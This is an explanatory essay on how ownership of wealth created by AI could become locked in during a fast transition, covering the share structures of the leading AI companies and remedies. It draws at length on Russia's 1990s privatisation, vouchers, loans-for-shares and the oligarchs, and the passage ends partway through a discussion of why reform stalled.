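# How ownership of AI-created wealth could be locked in during a fast transition, and how to prevent it

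## What is owned, who owns it now, and what lock-in means

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that people now do for pay. If it does, a good part of the income that households now receive as wages would go instead to the companies that own the AI systems and the computers that run them, and so to those companies' owners. In a fast transition, the shift to an AI-driven economy would happen within years, faster than laws and institutions usually adapt. The people who happen to own the companies at the start may then keep the income, and the influence it buys, for a very long time. Lock-in means that a distribution of ownership persists because the owners can resist or outlast attempts to change it.

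### What a share gives its holder

A company divides its ownership into shares, and equity means a holding of those shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits. The company may pay these out as dividends or reinvest them, in which case the holder gains through a higher share price. The share usually also carries a vote for the board of directors. The holder can sell it, which is easy when the shares trade on a stock exchange and hard when the company is private. Lawyers can separate these rights, and at the AI companies they have done so extensively.

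Founders receive their shares when they set up the company and the shares are worth almost nothing. Employees receive shares as part of their pay, and investors buy them for cash. A foundation may hold equity because it existed before the business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which kept a stake when the business became a for-profit company. Suppliers may also buy shares in a customer. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in stages as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. Amazon, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, got part of its stake through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

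Every time a company sells new shares, the percentages of its existing owners fall. This is dilution:

- A founder owns 60 of a company's 100 shares, which is 60 percent.
- The company creates 50 new shares and sells them to an investor.
- The founder now owns 60 of 150 shares, which is 40 percent.

In general, someone with a fraction *s* of *N* shares who buys none of *M* new ones ends up with *s* × *N*/(*N* + *M*). If the investor paid a fair price, the founder is no poorer that day, because the company now has the cash and 40 percent of the larger company is worth what 60 percent of the smaller one was. But the founder has given up a third of their claim on any unexpected later gains, and the argument about AI wealth is about those gains.

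Anthropic (2026) reported selling about 1.1 billion new shares in its flotation, its first sale of shares to the public, and another 313 million to business partners. The size of Amazon's stake implies a total of roughly 13.4 billion shares afterwards, so every earlier owner who bought none of the new shares ended up with a percentage stake about a tenth smaller.

### Who owns the leading AI companies

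Three companies with leading AI laboratories took steps to go public in 2026, and two have done so. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now contains the AI laboratory xAI, raised a record $75 billion in June. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its total rose to $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. OpenAI appears to have done no more than file confidential paperwork, on 8 June. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company was undecided on timing because some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company".

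Anthropic's filings are the most detailed, and they show how much the division of votes can differ from the division of profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's five classes of share as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
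| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Class F is a single share, and new issues of stock cannot dilute it. The seven co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), or about an eighth of the company's shares in total. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that equity. After they do, they will together hold about one fortieth of the shares but still have 50.1 percent of the general vote.

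The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust elects the other four, and the trustees choose their own successors. On paper, then, the board answers to people who gain nothing from the share price. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust, which takes charge only once enough founders have left. The Class F share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

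The largest outside owners have no general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Amazon had invested about $18 billion, so its money had grown roughly ninefold. That excludes notes it has yet to convert, which could raise its stake to 23.6 percent. Members of the public who bought on the first day paid a price that valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the company would have to be worth more than $13 trillion for them to match Amazon's return. Anthropic has also set aside equity for charitable purposes, about 5 percent of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund.

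After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft held 27 percent, and other investors and employees held the remaining 47 percent. Any shares OpenAI has issued since then will have diluted holders who did not buy more. Although Microsoft's stake is slightly larger, only the foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). The foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, so a large charitable stake evidently does not guarantee a large flow of money to the public.

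Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Investors can no longer buy shares in xAI alone, because SpaceX acquired it after it had merged with the social network X, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect most of the board. Before the flotation, Musk owned 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). These figures imply that he owned about half of all the shares. An amended filing in June put his share of the votes after the sale above 82 percent, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026).

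None of this is unique to AI. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, and investors have not obviously suffered from the practice. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. So the stock market is unlikely to force founders to give up their votes, but it does let outsiders buy a claim on the profits at the market price.

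Shares in the laboratories also leave out some of the income from AI. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner puts its total commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion. Suppliers receive this money before there is any profit for shareholders to divide. The contracts also give suppliers some rights that their non-voting shares do not, for instance over what happens if Anthropic fails to pay the rent, although Zinner notes that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights as pressure. Anyone who wants the public to own part of AI's income has to decide whether to include only the laboratories or also the firms that make the chips and run the data centres.

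### Who owns shares at all

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet have millions of shareholders, so ordinary savers receive part of what these companies gain from AI, but only a small part. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the wealthiest 1 percent of US households held about half of all company shares and mutual funds in 2025, the wealthiest tenth held close to nine-tenths, and the poorer half held about 1 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the concentration because they leave out shares inside workplace pension plans, which more people have. Gallup surveys find that a little over 60 percent of American adults own some stock, counting funds and retirement accounts, but most of them own very little.

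There is no worldwide register of shareholders, so the number of people who own no shares has to be inferred. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of the world's adults, about 2.5 billion people, owned 2 percent of all household wealth. That 2 percent includes houses, land, livestock and cash, which leaves almost no room for shares. Billions of adults very probably have no stake in any listed company, let alone an AI company.

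### Why a rising capital share matters

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets instead of to workers. In rich countries it has usually been about a third or a little more. Most people live mainly on income from work, which is why the unequal ownership of company shares has been tolerable.

The arithmetic is short. Let *α* be the capital share, let *w* be a group's share of all wages, and let *k* be its share of all income from assets. The group's share of national income is then

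(1 − *α*) × *w* + *α* × *k*.

Suppose a group earns 20 percent of all wages and 1 percent of all income from assets. These figures are invented, but plausible for the poorer half of a rich country. With a capital share of 35 percent, the group receives 13.4 percent of national income. With a capital share of 80 percent, it receives 4.8 percent. Its shares of wages and of asset income have not changed, but more of national income now goes to assets, where its share is much smaller. Each one-point rise in the capital share changes the group's share of national income by *k* − *w* points, where *k* is its share of asset income and *w* its share of wages. Here that is a loss of 0.19 points. A group with equal shares of both would lose nothing.

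A group's income can rise even as its share of the total falls. If AI tripled national income in the meantime, 4.8 percent of the new total would be slightly more than 13.4 percent of the old one, and the group could buy at least as much as before. Someone who cares only about living standards may therefore be less alarmed than someone who cares about relative standing or about who can sway elections. But this depends on both the growth and the profits arriving. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and competition among AI companies could pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. Investors who buy at today's share prices are betting that this will not happen.

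### Three things that can persist

People who warn of lock-in do not all fear the same thing, and the differences affect what would count as a remedy.

One fear is that ownership will stay highly concentrated, whoever the owners are. The top 1 percent could hold half of all shares in both 2026 and 2056 even if hardly any family stayed in the group throughout. The Federal Reserve's figures measure only this kind of persistence, because they track ranks in the distribution rather than named households. Whether concentration grows, shrinks or stays the same depends mostly on the returns that large and small owners earn and on how much they save, which economists study with models of wealth shares.

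In another kind of lock-in, the same people, their heirs, or the same institutions stay on top. This could happen in a country with only moderate inequality, if nobody ever rose or fell. Under Anthropic's charter, the founders' control lapses when most of them have gone, but the trust can continue indefinitely with new trustees. Such persistence can be deliberate and well meant, as it is with the trust. People who oppose lock-in of private fortunes often want something very like it for public ones, because a public fund that any new government could empty would not be worth much.

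The third is political power, the ability of owners to shape the rules that govern their ownership. It is the hardest of the three to measure and probably the most serious, since owners who can block a tax or write a regulation can protect the other two. It also need not depend on shareholder votes. Amazon cannot outvote other Anthropic shareholders, but a company of its size has other ways to be heard in Washington. A founder who gives away nearly all of a fortune and keeps the controlling vote has reduced the concentration of wealth but not of power.

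### The remedies on offer

Proposals for preventing or undoing lock-in fall into five groups. Companies can promise in advance to share extreme gains, as OpenAI once did in another form by capping what its investors could earn. Governments can acquire public stakes, meaning company equity held by a state or public body. Citizens can receive shares, which give each person an asset as well as an income. A public fund can own assets on everyone's behalf and pay out part of the return. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a fund for the United States in June 2026. Taxes on profits, wealth or inheritance can come after the fortunes exist, but by then the legislature has to pass them over the owners' objections.

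## How Russian state industry passed to a few owners, 1992–2003

In 1991 the Russian state owned almost all of the country's industry. Twelve years later, 22 private business groups controlled about two-fifths of the sales and jobs in a large sample of its biggest firms. The crooked loans-for-shares scheme of 1995–96 was only part of the cause, though people often tell it as the whole story. In that scheme, businessmen lent the state money against company stakes and then acquired the stakes. Two-thirds of Russian industry had left state hands before it began, on terms that favoured the factories' existing managers. Afterwards, the new owners concentrated ownership further at the expense of smaller shareholders.

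### Vouchers for the public, better terms for insiders

Anatoly Chubais took charge of the committee for state property in October 1991, under President Boris Yeltsin. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) explains the thinking behind his privatisation programme. All three economists took part in the reform, so they are well informed but not neutral. They argued that state firms wasted money because politicians used them to create jobs and win votes, and subsidised them in return. Their solution was to remove the firms from politicians' control quickly, while the reformers still held office.

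The reformers could not freely choose the new owners, because lobbies of managers and employees controlled the parliament and managers already ran the factories from day to day. The reformers rejected Poland's plan to place shares in large investment funds that would supervise managers, partly because they feared that politicians would take over the funds and partly because the managers would have fought it. To win consent, they gave local governments the proceeds from selling small shops and gave insiders first claim on the larger companies. Insiders are managers and employees who obtain shares in their own firm on better terms than outsiders.

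Each large or medium-sized firm became a company whose shares the state held, and its workforce then chose one of three packages. By July 1993, 6,477 firms had registered as companies, and their workforces had chosen as follows.

| Package | What insiders could get | Price | Firms choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 percent for workers, without votes; 5 percent for top managers; a further 10 percent for both | Workers' 25 percent free, managers' 5 percent at a token price, the rest at 30 percent below book value | 21.0 percent |
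| 2 | 51 percent for workers and managers together, with votes; a further 5 percent later | 1.7 times the book value of July 1992 | 77.8 percent |
| 3 | Up to 40 percent for managers who promised to keep the firm out of bankruptcy | Very low | 1.3 percent |

High inflation made the price in package 2 very low within months, and employees could pay it with vouchers or the firm's retained profits. They usually said they chose this package because outsiders might otherwise take control.

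A typical firm then offered the public up to 30 percent of its shares at an auction that accepted only vouchers, which were certificates with a face value of 10,000 rubles. Between October 1992 and January 1993, 150 million people could each collect one at a savings bank for 25 rubles, or about five US cents. By the end of January, people had collected almost 97 percent of the vouchers.

A citizen could bid the voucher at an auction, exchange it for shares in their own workplace or in a voucher fund, or sell it without having to judge any company. On the largest Moscow exchange, 60,000 to 100,000 vouchers changed hands each day, at less than $10 each for most of the first year.

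The reformers deliberately let people resell their vouchers. They could not force large shareholders on the managers, so they hoped investors would become large shareholders by buying vouchers in bulk from people who preferred cash and spending them all on one company. This happened at ZIL, for example, a Moscow truck maker with more than 100,000 employees. ZIL offered 30 percent of its shares, and seven investors who appeared to have business ties with one another took 28 percent.

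Voucher funds worked on the same principle but collected vouchers from people who wanted to stay invested. By mid-1993 there were about 550 funds, with 12 million shareholders and 25 million vouchers, a sixth of the total. The three largest held 1.8 million, 1.1 million and 0.95 million. The funds had put only about a third of their vouchers into companies. Until shortly before then, they had also actively traded vouchers, buying where the price was low and selling where it was higher. Most took no interest in how companies were run. Alpha Capital, the second largest, was an exception. It bought a tenth of a Moscow cake factory called Bolshevik and pressed the firms it owned to pay dividends. Bolshevik's managers asked the government, without success, to make the fund sell its stake.

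*Praise for the Voucher*, a Moscow Times comment piece from the last weeks of the scheme, reported that more than 12,000 medium and large companies had been auctioned in 18 months. According to Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's later book, also called *Privatizing Russia*, two-thirds of industry was in private hands and 40 million Russians held company shares when the programme closed on 1 July 1994. But 40 million is little more than a quarter of the people who could collect a voucher, so even allowing for children whose parents invested on their behalf, a great many recipients ended up with no shares.

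### How the managers kept control

On paper, package 2 made the workforce the controlling owner. Two researchers at the property committee, Joseph Blasi and Katharina Pistor, asked the managers of 55 firms who held the shares after the auctions and the first resales. Insiders held an average of 70 percent in Blasi's firms and 61 percent in Pistor's, while outsiders held 14 and 19 percent. Managers alone held 17 percent in Blasi's firms, although the subsidised schemes gave them only 5 to 10 percent. They had bought the rest from workers and at auctions, sometimes with money borrowed from the company. These figures are rough because the samples were small and managers reported their own holdings, but the two surveys agree that insiders held most of the shares.

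With 17 percent of the shares, managers had a majority of the votes only because workers voted with them. Some workers were loyal to a boss who kept paying them, some had formally handed the manager their votes in trust, and others voted with managers who had threatened to dismiss them. Boycko and colleagues report that managers also used cruder methods, such as physically threatening challengers at shareholder meetings, rigging the count, and changing the company's rules from one vote per share to one vote per shareholder. Some refused to enter outsiders' purchases in the share register, which in practice left the buyers without proof of ownership. One Moscow hotel's managers disguised its name before the auction to keep bidders away, but they failed, and the hotel was the second most valuable company sold in the programme's first seven months.

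### What the auctions said Russian industry was worth

Because vouchers had a market price and the ruble was convertible, Boycko and colleagues could use the auction results to estimate the value of all Russian industry. Firms auctioned by the end of June 1993 made up about 15 percent of Russian industry, and investors had bought about 20 percent of their equity, or about 3 percent of all industrial equity. They had paid roughly 15 million vouchers, worth at most $10 each, or $150 million in total, which implies that all of Russian industry was worth about $5 billion. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as much as $10 billion, the value of one large American corporation. The range from $5 billion to $10 billion equals $33 to $67 for each person entitled to a voucher. The sample did not include the most valuable oil, gas and metals companies, so the true total would have been higher, but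 still low.

The prices of individual companies were even stranger. ZIL was valued at about $16 million. Uralmash, an engineering company with 34,000 workers, was valued at less than a chocolate factory with 1,500. Investors valued American manufacturers at about $100,000 per employee and Russian ones at about $100.

Russian firms were valued at about a thousandth as much per worker as Western firms. Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones, so one might have expected the firms to be worth about a tenth as much per worker, even with old machinery. Boycko and colleagues concluded that buyers expected employees, managers and the government to take about 99 percent of the value before outside shareholders received anything. A shortage of money does not explain the low valuations, since perhaps $15 billion had left Russia in 1992 alone and foreigners were free to bid.

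This made the voucher a poor asset for an ordinary household but made large blocks cheap for anyone who thought they could defend them. A million vouchers, about as many as the third-largest fund held, cost less than $10 million. A fifth of ZIL cost about $3 million. A trader who had made a few million dollars in the last Soviet years could buy a large stake in heavy industry from people to whom the shares were worth almost nothing.

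### Loans for shares

In 1995 the state still held large stakes in the leading oil and metals companies, but parliament had banned the sale of its oil shares. The government also badly needed cash. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation that year, but by September it had received $36 million. In March Vladimir Potanin, the head of Uneximbank, had proposed to the cabinet that the government borrow against its shares, which would raise money without formally selling them.

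Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, sets out how it worked:

- Businessmen bid for the right to lend the government money, and the state gave each winner a block of shares to manage as security.
- The government had until September 1996 to repay.
- If it did not repay, the lender could auction the block, recover the loan from the proceeds and keep 30 percent of any gain.

The original list had 43 companies. Managers at most of these companies got their firms removed, which left 16, and 12 of those attracted bids. The loans came to about $800 million. The government repaid none of them, and the lenders then sold the shares they held as collateral, usually to themselves.

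The 30 percent rule gives the lender a reason to seek a high price only if someone else buys the block. Let *L* be the loan, *P* the price at the final auction and *V* the value of the block. A lender who sells to a stranger gains 0.3 × (*P* − *L*). A lender who buys the block gains *V* − *L* − 0.7 × (*P* − *L*), which is greatest when *P* is barely above *L*. In the case of the oil company Yukos, the loan was $159 million, and the block was worth about $298 million at stock market prices when the deadline came. Selling it to someone else at that price would have earned the lender about $42 million, while buying it for just over the amount of the loan earned nearly $139 million. The state ended up with $159.8 million instead of the roughly $257 million it would have received from a sale at the market price.

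All this depended on having no serious rival, so the organisers kept rivals out. They often won the auctions themselves, bidding through companies that nobody had heard of. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reported two bids for 51 percent of the oil company Sibneft, of $100.3 million and $100.1 million, with each side's bank guaranteeing the other side's offer. Officials rejected a third bank, Inkombank, saying its application was 24 minutes late, which it denied, and the rules excluded foreigners. Surgutneftegaz, another oil company, held its auction in the Siberian town of Surgut on a day when the local airport closed, and its own pension fund won. More than once, a disqualified bidder publicly opened its envelope to reveal an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars above the winning one. Treisman adds that some of these bidders may not have had the money, but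 he does not dispute that the process looked corrupt.

The favourite in the June 1996 presidential election was Gennady Zyuganov, a Communist whom most people expected to cancel the deals. The lenders could not take full ownership until September, so they would have lost their blocks of shares if Yeltsin had been defeated. *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies*, a Moscow Times editorial, noted this timing in the week of the last auctions. The former prime minister Yegor Gaidar disliked how the auctions were run, but thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme.

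Treisman is not convinced that the scheme won Yeltsin much support. The tycoons already had good reason to fear a Communist president, and Vladimir Gusinsky put his television network behind Yeltsin despite winning nothing in the auctions. The election also doesn't explain why the government let the bankers keep the shares after Yeltsin won. It could have raised $800 million, taken back the shares and resold them for more, but instead it made Potanin a deputy prime minister. Treisman guesses that the reformers did not dare to fight the bankers while Yeltsin was awaiting heart surgery. When he wrote, nobody had made a specific allegation of bribery, although the tycoons had since fallen out with the reformers and had newspapers that could have published one.

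### Were the stakes cheap?

Treisman used share prices to test the popular view that Russia's best companies were sold very cheaply, since most of the auctioned companies already traded in Moscow when the auctions began. At October 1995 prices, the 12 blocks of shares were together worth $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, or about 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market. The 12 companies' revenues were less than 9 percent of national income, and the national electricity company alone had more revenue than all 12 combined.

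The table below gives his figures, in millions of dollars, for the companies with enough data. The state's receipts exclude the lender's 30 percent share of the gain.

| Company | Block | Winner | Loan | State received | Market value, Oct 1995 | Discount, 1995 prices | Discount, 1996 prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novolipetsk (steel) | 14.84% | Outside businessmen | 31 | 31 | 31.6 | 2% | 7% |
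| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Potanin | 170.1 | 230.2 | 263.6 | 13% | 28% |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | 100.1 | 107.3 | 128.1 | 16% | 53% |
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 159 | 159.8 | 290.5 | 45% | 46% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | Its managers | 88.3 | 88.3 | 288.3 | 69% | 89% |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | Its managers | 35 | 41 | 383 | 89% | 88% |

Governments usually price shares below the market to make sure the shares sell. Two studies of privatisations elsewhere, one covering 10 emerging markets and the other 630 share offerings worldwide, both found an average discount of about 34 percent. By that standard, Potanin and Berezovsky paid a respectable price and Khodorkovsky a somewhat low one. The bargains went to the "red directors", Soviet-era managers who bought shares in firms they already ran. Of the total discount of $727 million on the five companies other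 than Novolipetsk, $542 million went to the managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz.

Treisman also argues that buyers had good reason to demand a discount. Yukos and Norilsk Nickel each had debts of $2 billion to $3 billion, according to their new owners. Berezovsky looked abroad for partners in Sibneft and found none, and the financier George Soros reportedly advised him to sell up and leave. In 1997, auctions of stakes in five other oil companies failed for lack of bidders. At the end of 1999, Yukos was worth $235 million on the stock market, down from $646 million when the scheme began.

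These arguments show that the whole economy was not sold in a dozen auctions, but they are weaker on whether the price was fair. The discounts are quite different if calculated at the share prices of August and September 1996, when the government could still have redeemed the blocks. Adding up Treisman's figures for Potanin, Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky gives a combined discount of 27 percent at 1995 prices, which is below the international norm, and 41 percent at 1996 prices, which is above it.

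The benchmark of 34 percent also comes from a different kind of sale. It measures how far newly issued shares rise on their first day of trading, after a government has offered them to many investors at once. The Russian winners bought large blocks. Whoever controlled a Russian firm could take most of its income, so a block that brought control was worth much more per share than the small lots whose trading set the market price. In Treisman's defence, control was far from certain in 1995, since the winners still had to remove managers with friends in the police and sometimes in organised crime. Treisman's calculation also covers only the pledged shares. The Moscow Times reported that Menatep, Khodorkovsky's bank, had won 78 percent of Yukos through an affiliate, and the 33 percent beyond the pledged shares probably came from a separate sale in return for promises of investment.

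Treisman's discount for Surgutneftegaz, one of his figures for the red directors, needs to be corrected downward. The winner, the company's pension fund, also had to pay $227 million of the company's overdue taxes within ten days, which Treisman notes but does not count in the discount. If the share price already reflected that debt, the fund paid about $315 million in total for a block worth roughly $379 million once the debt was cleared, a discount of 17 percent instead of 69. The $342 million discount on the sale to LUKoil's managers has no such explanation, and it alone was nearly twice the combined discount of the three famous outsiders.

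Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova had all worked on Russian reform and at first supported fast privatisation. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they argue that a profit motive leads owners to improve a company only if stealing from it is harder. This criticism would apply even if the companies had been sold at a fair price. Russia had no courts or regulators able to stop self-dealing, in which the people who control a company make it trade on bad terms with firms they own privately. Managers who gained control through the voucher programme therefore looted their companies. Loans for shares then handed some of the largest companies to men who had grown rich by skimming and could use the proceeds to corrupt officials and block laws that might have restrained them. The paper's main example is Yukos, which in 1996 reported selling its oil for about $4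 a barrel less than it should have fetched. The three estimate that Khodorkovsky took more than 30 cents of every dollar of revenue. They would have built the legal controls first and sold the largest firms later, although they accept that managers of state firms would have gone on stealing in the meantime.

Treisman bases his answer on how the companies performed afterwards. Between 1999 and 2003, the oil companies that outsiders had bought through the scheme raised output by 62 percent, the two that red directors had bought by 46 percent, and three state-owned ones by 15 percent. Yukos and Sibneft more than doubled their investment in oil fields between 1998 and 2003. Treisman had published an earlier version of this argument with Shleifer, who helped design the voucher programme, but the output figures come from the OECD and are hard to dispute.

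The two sides mostly describe different years. Black and his co-authors wrote when the looting was recent and the recovery had barely begun, and Treisman agrees that for about three years the winners did everything they could to squeeze out other shareholders. The companies improved once few other shareholders remained. That may have been good for Russian growth, but it did not help the people who had already lost their claim on the gains.

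### Who owned Russian industry in 2003

*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) defines an oligarch as a businessman with enough resources to influence national politics, without implying any moral judgment. Its data came from a World Bank project in the summer of 2003 to identify the real owners of the largest firms in 45 sectors of the economy, about 1,700 firms in all. Economists and business journalists interviewed investment banks, consultancies and information agencies to find out who controlled each firm. If it was another company, they asked who controlled that one, and continued through more than 500 intermediate owners until they reached people, governments or foreign firms. They found 627 ultimate owners, counting business partners who always appeared together as one.

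Guriev and Rachinsky credited each owner with a part of each firm proportional to its stake, so a group holding 60 percent of a company's shares counted as controlling 60 percent of its jobs. The 22 largest private Russian groups each had more than 20 billion rubles of annual sales (about $700 million) or more than 20,000 workers. Together they controlled 42 percent of employment and 39 percent of sales in the sample. The federal government controlled 15 percent of employment and 26 percent of sales, and foreign owners controlled 3 percent of employment and 8 percent of sales.

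The sample consists of the biggest firms in big sectors, so the shares for the whole economy were probably lower. However, the proportional method understates the groups' control, because someone with 60 percent of a firm usually runs all of it. Counting majority-owned firms in full raises the 22 groups' share of employment to 47 percent. Concentration varied widely by industry. The groups had 72 percent of sales in oil, 80 percent in aluminium and 92 percent in other nonferrous metals, but 2 percent in beer and none in tobacco or confectionery. The ten largest families or groups owned 60.2 percent of the stock market.

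Guriev and Rachinsky find that only three of these men fit the story of a banker who got an oil company for a loan: Potanin, Khodorkovsky and Roman Abramovich, who was Berezovsky's junior partner at Sibneft. Vagit Alekperov of LUKoil and Vladimir Bogdanov of Surgutneftegaz also won auctions, but for stakes in companies they already controlled. The other 17 groups got their main assets in other ways, and some of their owners had tried to bid in loans for shares and been shut out.

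The older owners had mostly run the enterprises in Soviet times, or supervised them from a ministry, and used those positions to get shares when the firms were privatised. The younger ones had started out in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's partial reforms left two sets of prices in force, and people with the right access could buy goods at the official price and sell them at close to a market price. By 1992 most of the younger owners owned trading companies, banks or investment funds, so they had cash when almost nobody else did.

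Kakha Bendukidze used such money to buy vouchers in bulk and win control of Uralmash at auction, for a fraction of its later price. He then built an engineering group listed in London. David Yakobashvili and two partners borrowed $50,000 in 1992 and leased a production line at a Moscow dairy to make juice. They took over the dairy, then 13 other plants, and listed the company in New York in 2002. Neither business belonged to an insider or had anything to do with loans for shares. Both were among the smallest on the list.

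### What each stage contributed

More property changed hands on terms that favoured company insiders than in any other way. LUKoil's managers and employees held at least 36 percent of the company by 1996, according to one estimate that Treisman cites, and only a seventh of that came through loans for shares. The state gave away 58.9 percent of Gazprom, the gas monopoly, for vouchers. That stake was worth about $2.5 billion in October 1995, more than all the loans-for-shares stakes combined. Gazprom's workers received 15 percent of the company, and the public received 33.9 percent at auctions that Gazprom organised itself. The remaining 10 percent went to Gazprom in exchange for vouchers, and the company later sold it very cheaply to firms that belonged largely to its executives' relatives and associates.

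Free resale brought in a second group of owners, traders such as Bendukidze who had money but no factory. Resale probably sped up concentration more than it caused it. If the state had banned voucher sales, people could still have sold the shares they bought with their vouchers, though Boycko and colleagues thought it would have been very difficult to collect a large block that way. Slower resale might still have helped the recipients, who were selling at prices that implied 99 percent of the value would go to someone else. Households that waited another ten years could have sold at much higher prices, if managers had not taken their shares or the value of those shares by then.

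The rigged loans-for-shares auctions produced few owners but very rich ones. According to Treisman, only eight of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008 had any connection with the scheme. But in Guriev and Rachinsky's table, the groups of Abramovich, Khodorkovsky and Potanin account for about $48 billion, or 43 percent, of the 22 groups' estimated $110 billion of wealth in spring 2004. With Alekperov and Bogdanov included, the winners account for half of the wealth and 56 percent of the sales. Part of that comes from later purchases and the recovery of Russian share prices, and estimates of wealth are less reliable than sales figures. Still, the scheme mattered much more at the very top of the distribution than the number of winners or its tenth of the stock market suggests.

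The last stage did not require the state to sell anything. A controlling owner could have the company issue new shares to a friendly firm at far below their value. Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares, of which small investors hold 30. It issues 200 more at 10 cents each to a firm that the controlling owner secretly owns. The company is now worth $120 and has 300 shares, so each is worth 40 cents. The small investors' stake has fallen from 30 percent to 10 percent and its value from $30 to $12, and the $18 they lost has gone to the controlling owner. Treisman reports that Yukos used tricks of this general sort against Kenneth Dart, an American investor with about 12 percent of three of its subsidiaries, before settling with him. Khodorkovsky accused Dart of blocking a reorganisation in order to be bought out at an inflated price.

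By 2003 the main owner of the average oligarch-controlled firm in Guriev and Rachinsky's sample held 79 percent of its shares. In firms with other private Russian owners the figure was 74 percent, so concentrated ownership was typical of Russian business in general, even though these companies had begun with thousands of shareholders. By then Khodorkovsky and Potanin publicly championed good corporate governance, though both had still been taking value from outside investors as late as 1999.

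## Why the ownership lasted, and how other countries fared

For most of the 1990s, many of the people who had gained most from Russia's privatisation ignored or opposed laws that would have made property safe. The reformers had expected the new owners to want courts that enforced contracts and officials who could not take their factories away, and to press the government for both. Economists have given several explanations for why they did not.

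### Winners who stop reform halfway

Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) examined the record of the post-communist countries and found nearly the reverse of what earlier writers on economic reform had expected. Those writers had worried mainly about the losers. They thought closing factories and freeing prices would hurt people at first and bring benefits later, a pattern called the J-curve, and that angry voters might throw the reformers out in between. They usually advised shielding reforming governments from voters for a few years.

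Poland, one of the most thorough reformers, had seven prime ministers and three presidents between 1990 and 1997, while most of the slowest reformers kept the same president throughout. Voters removed reform governments in six of the eleven countries that had gone furthest, but Hellman found only two declines by 1994 in those six countries' World Bank scores for how far they had freed their economies, both from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. The most reformed countries also had the highest output in 1994 relative to 1989, at an average of 83 percent. The least reformed averaged 72 percent, and the two groups in between averaged 65 and 57 percent.

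Hellman argues that partial reform leaves gaps in an economy that some people can exploit to get rich quickly. Russia's early traders, for example, profited from the difference between two sets of prices. Similarly, if a government privatises firms but still hands out subsidised credit, managers can lend that credit on at high interest. Further reform would close these gaps, so the people who profit from them support reform until their gains peak and then resist it. A manager who had won control of a company through the voucher programme had good reason to support privatisation but oppose a law protecting the other shareholders.

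The winners also have a political advantage. They are few and rich, and each has a lot at stake, while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else. Reform takes many separate decisions, on matters such as banking rules and bankruptcy law, and most of them come up between elections, when voters have little say.

If Hellman is right, income should have concentrated most where governments stopped halfway. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has it all. Between 1987–88 and 1993–94, it rose by 18 percent in the most reformed countries, 30 percent in the least reformed, and 43 and 53 percent in the two groups between them. Russia's coefficient doubled before the loans-for-shares auctions, and the richest fifth of Russians increased their share of income by 20 percentage points over the same period.

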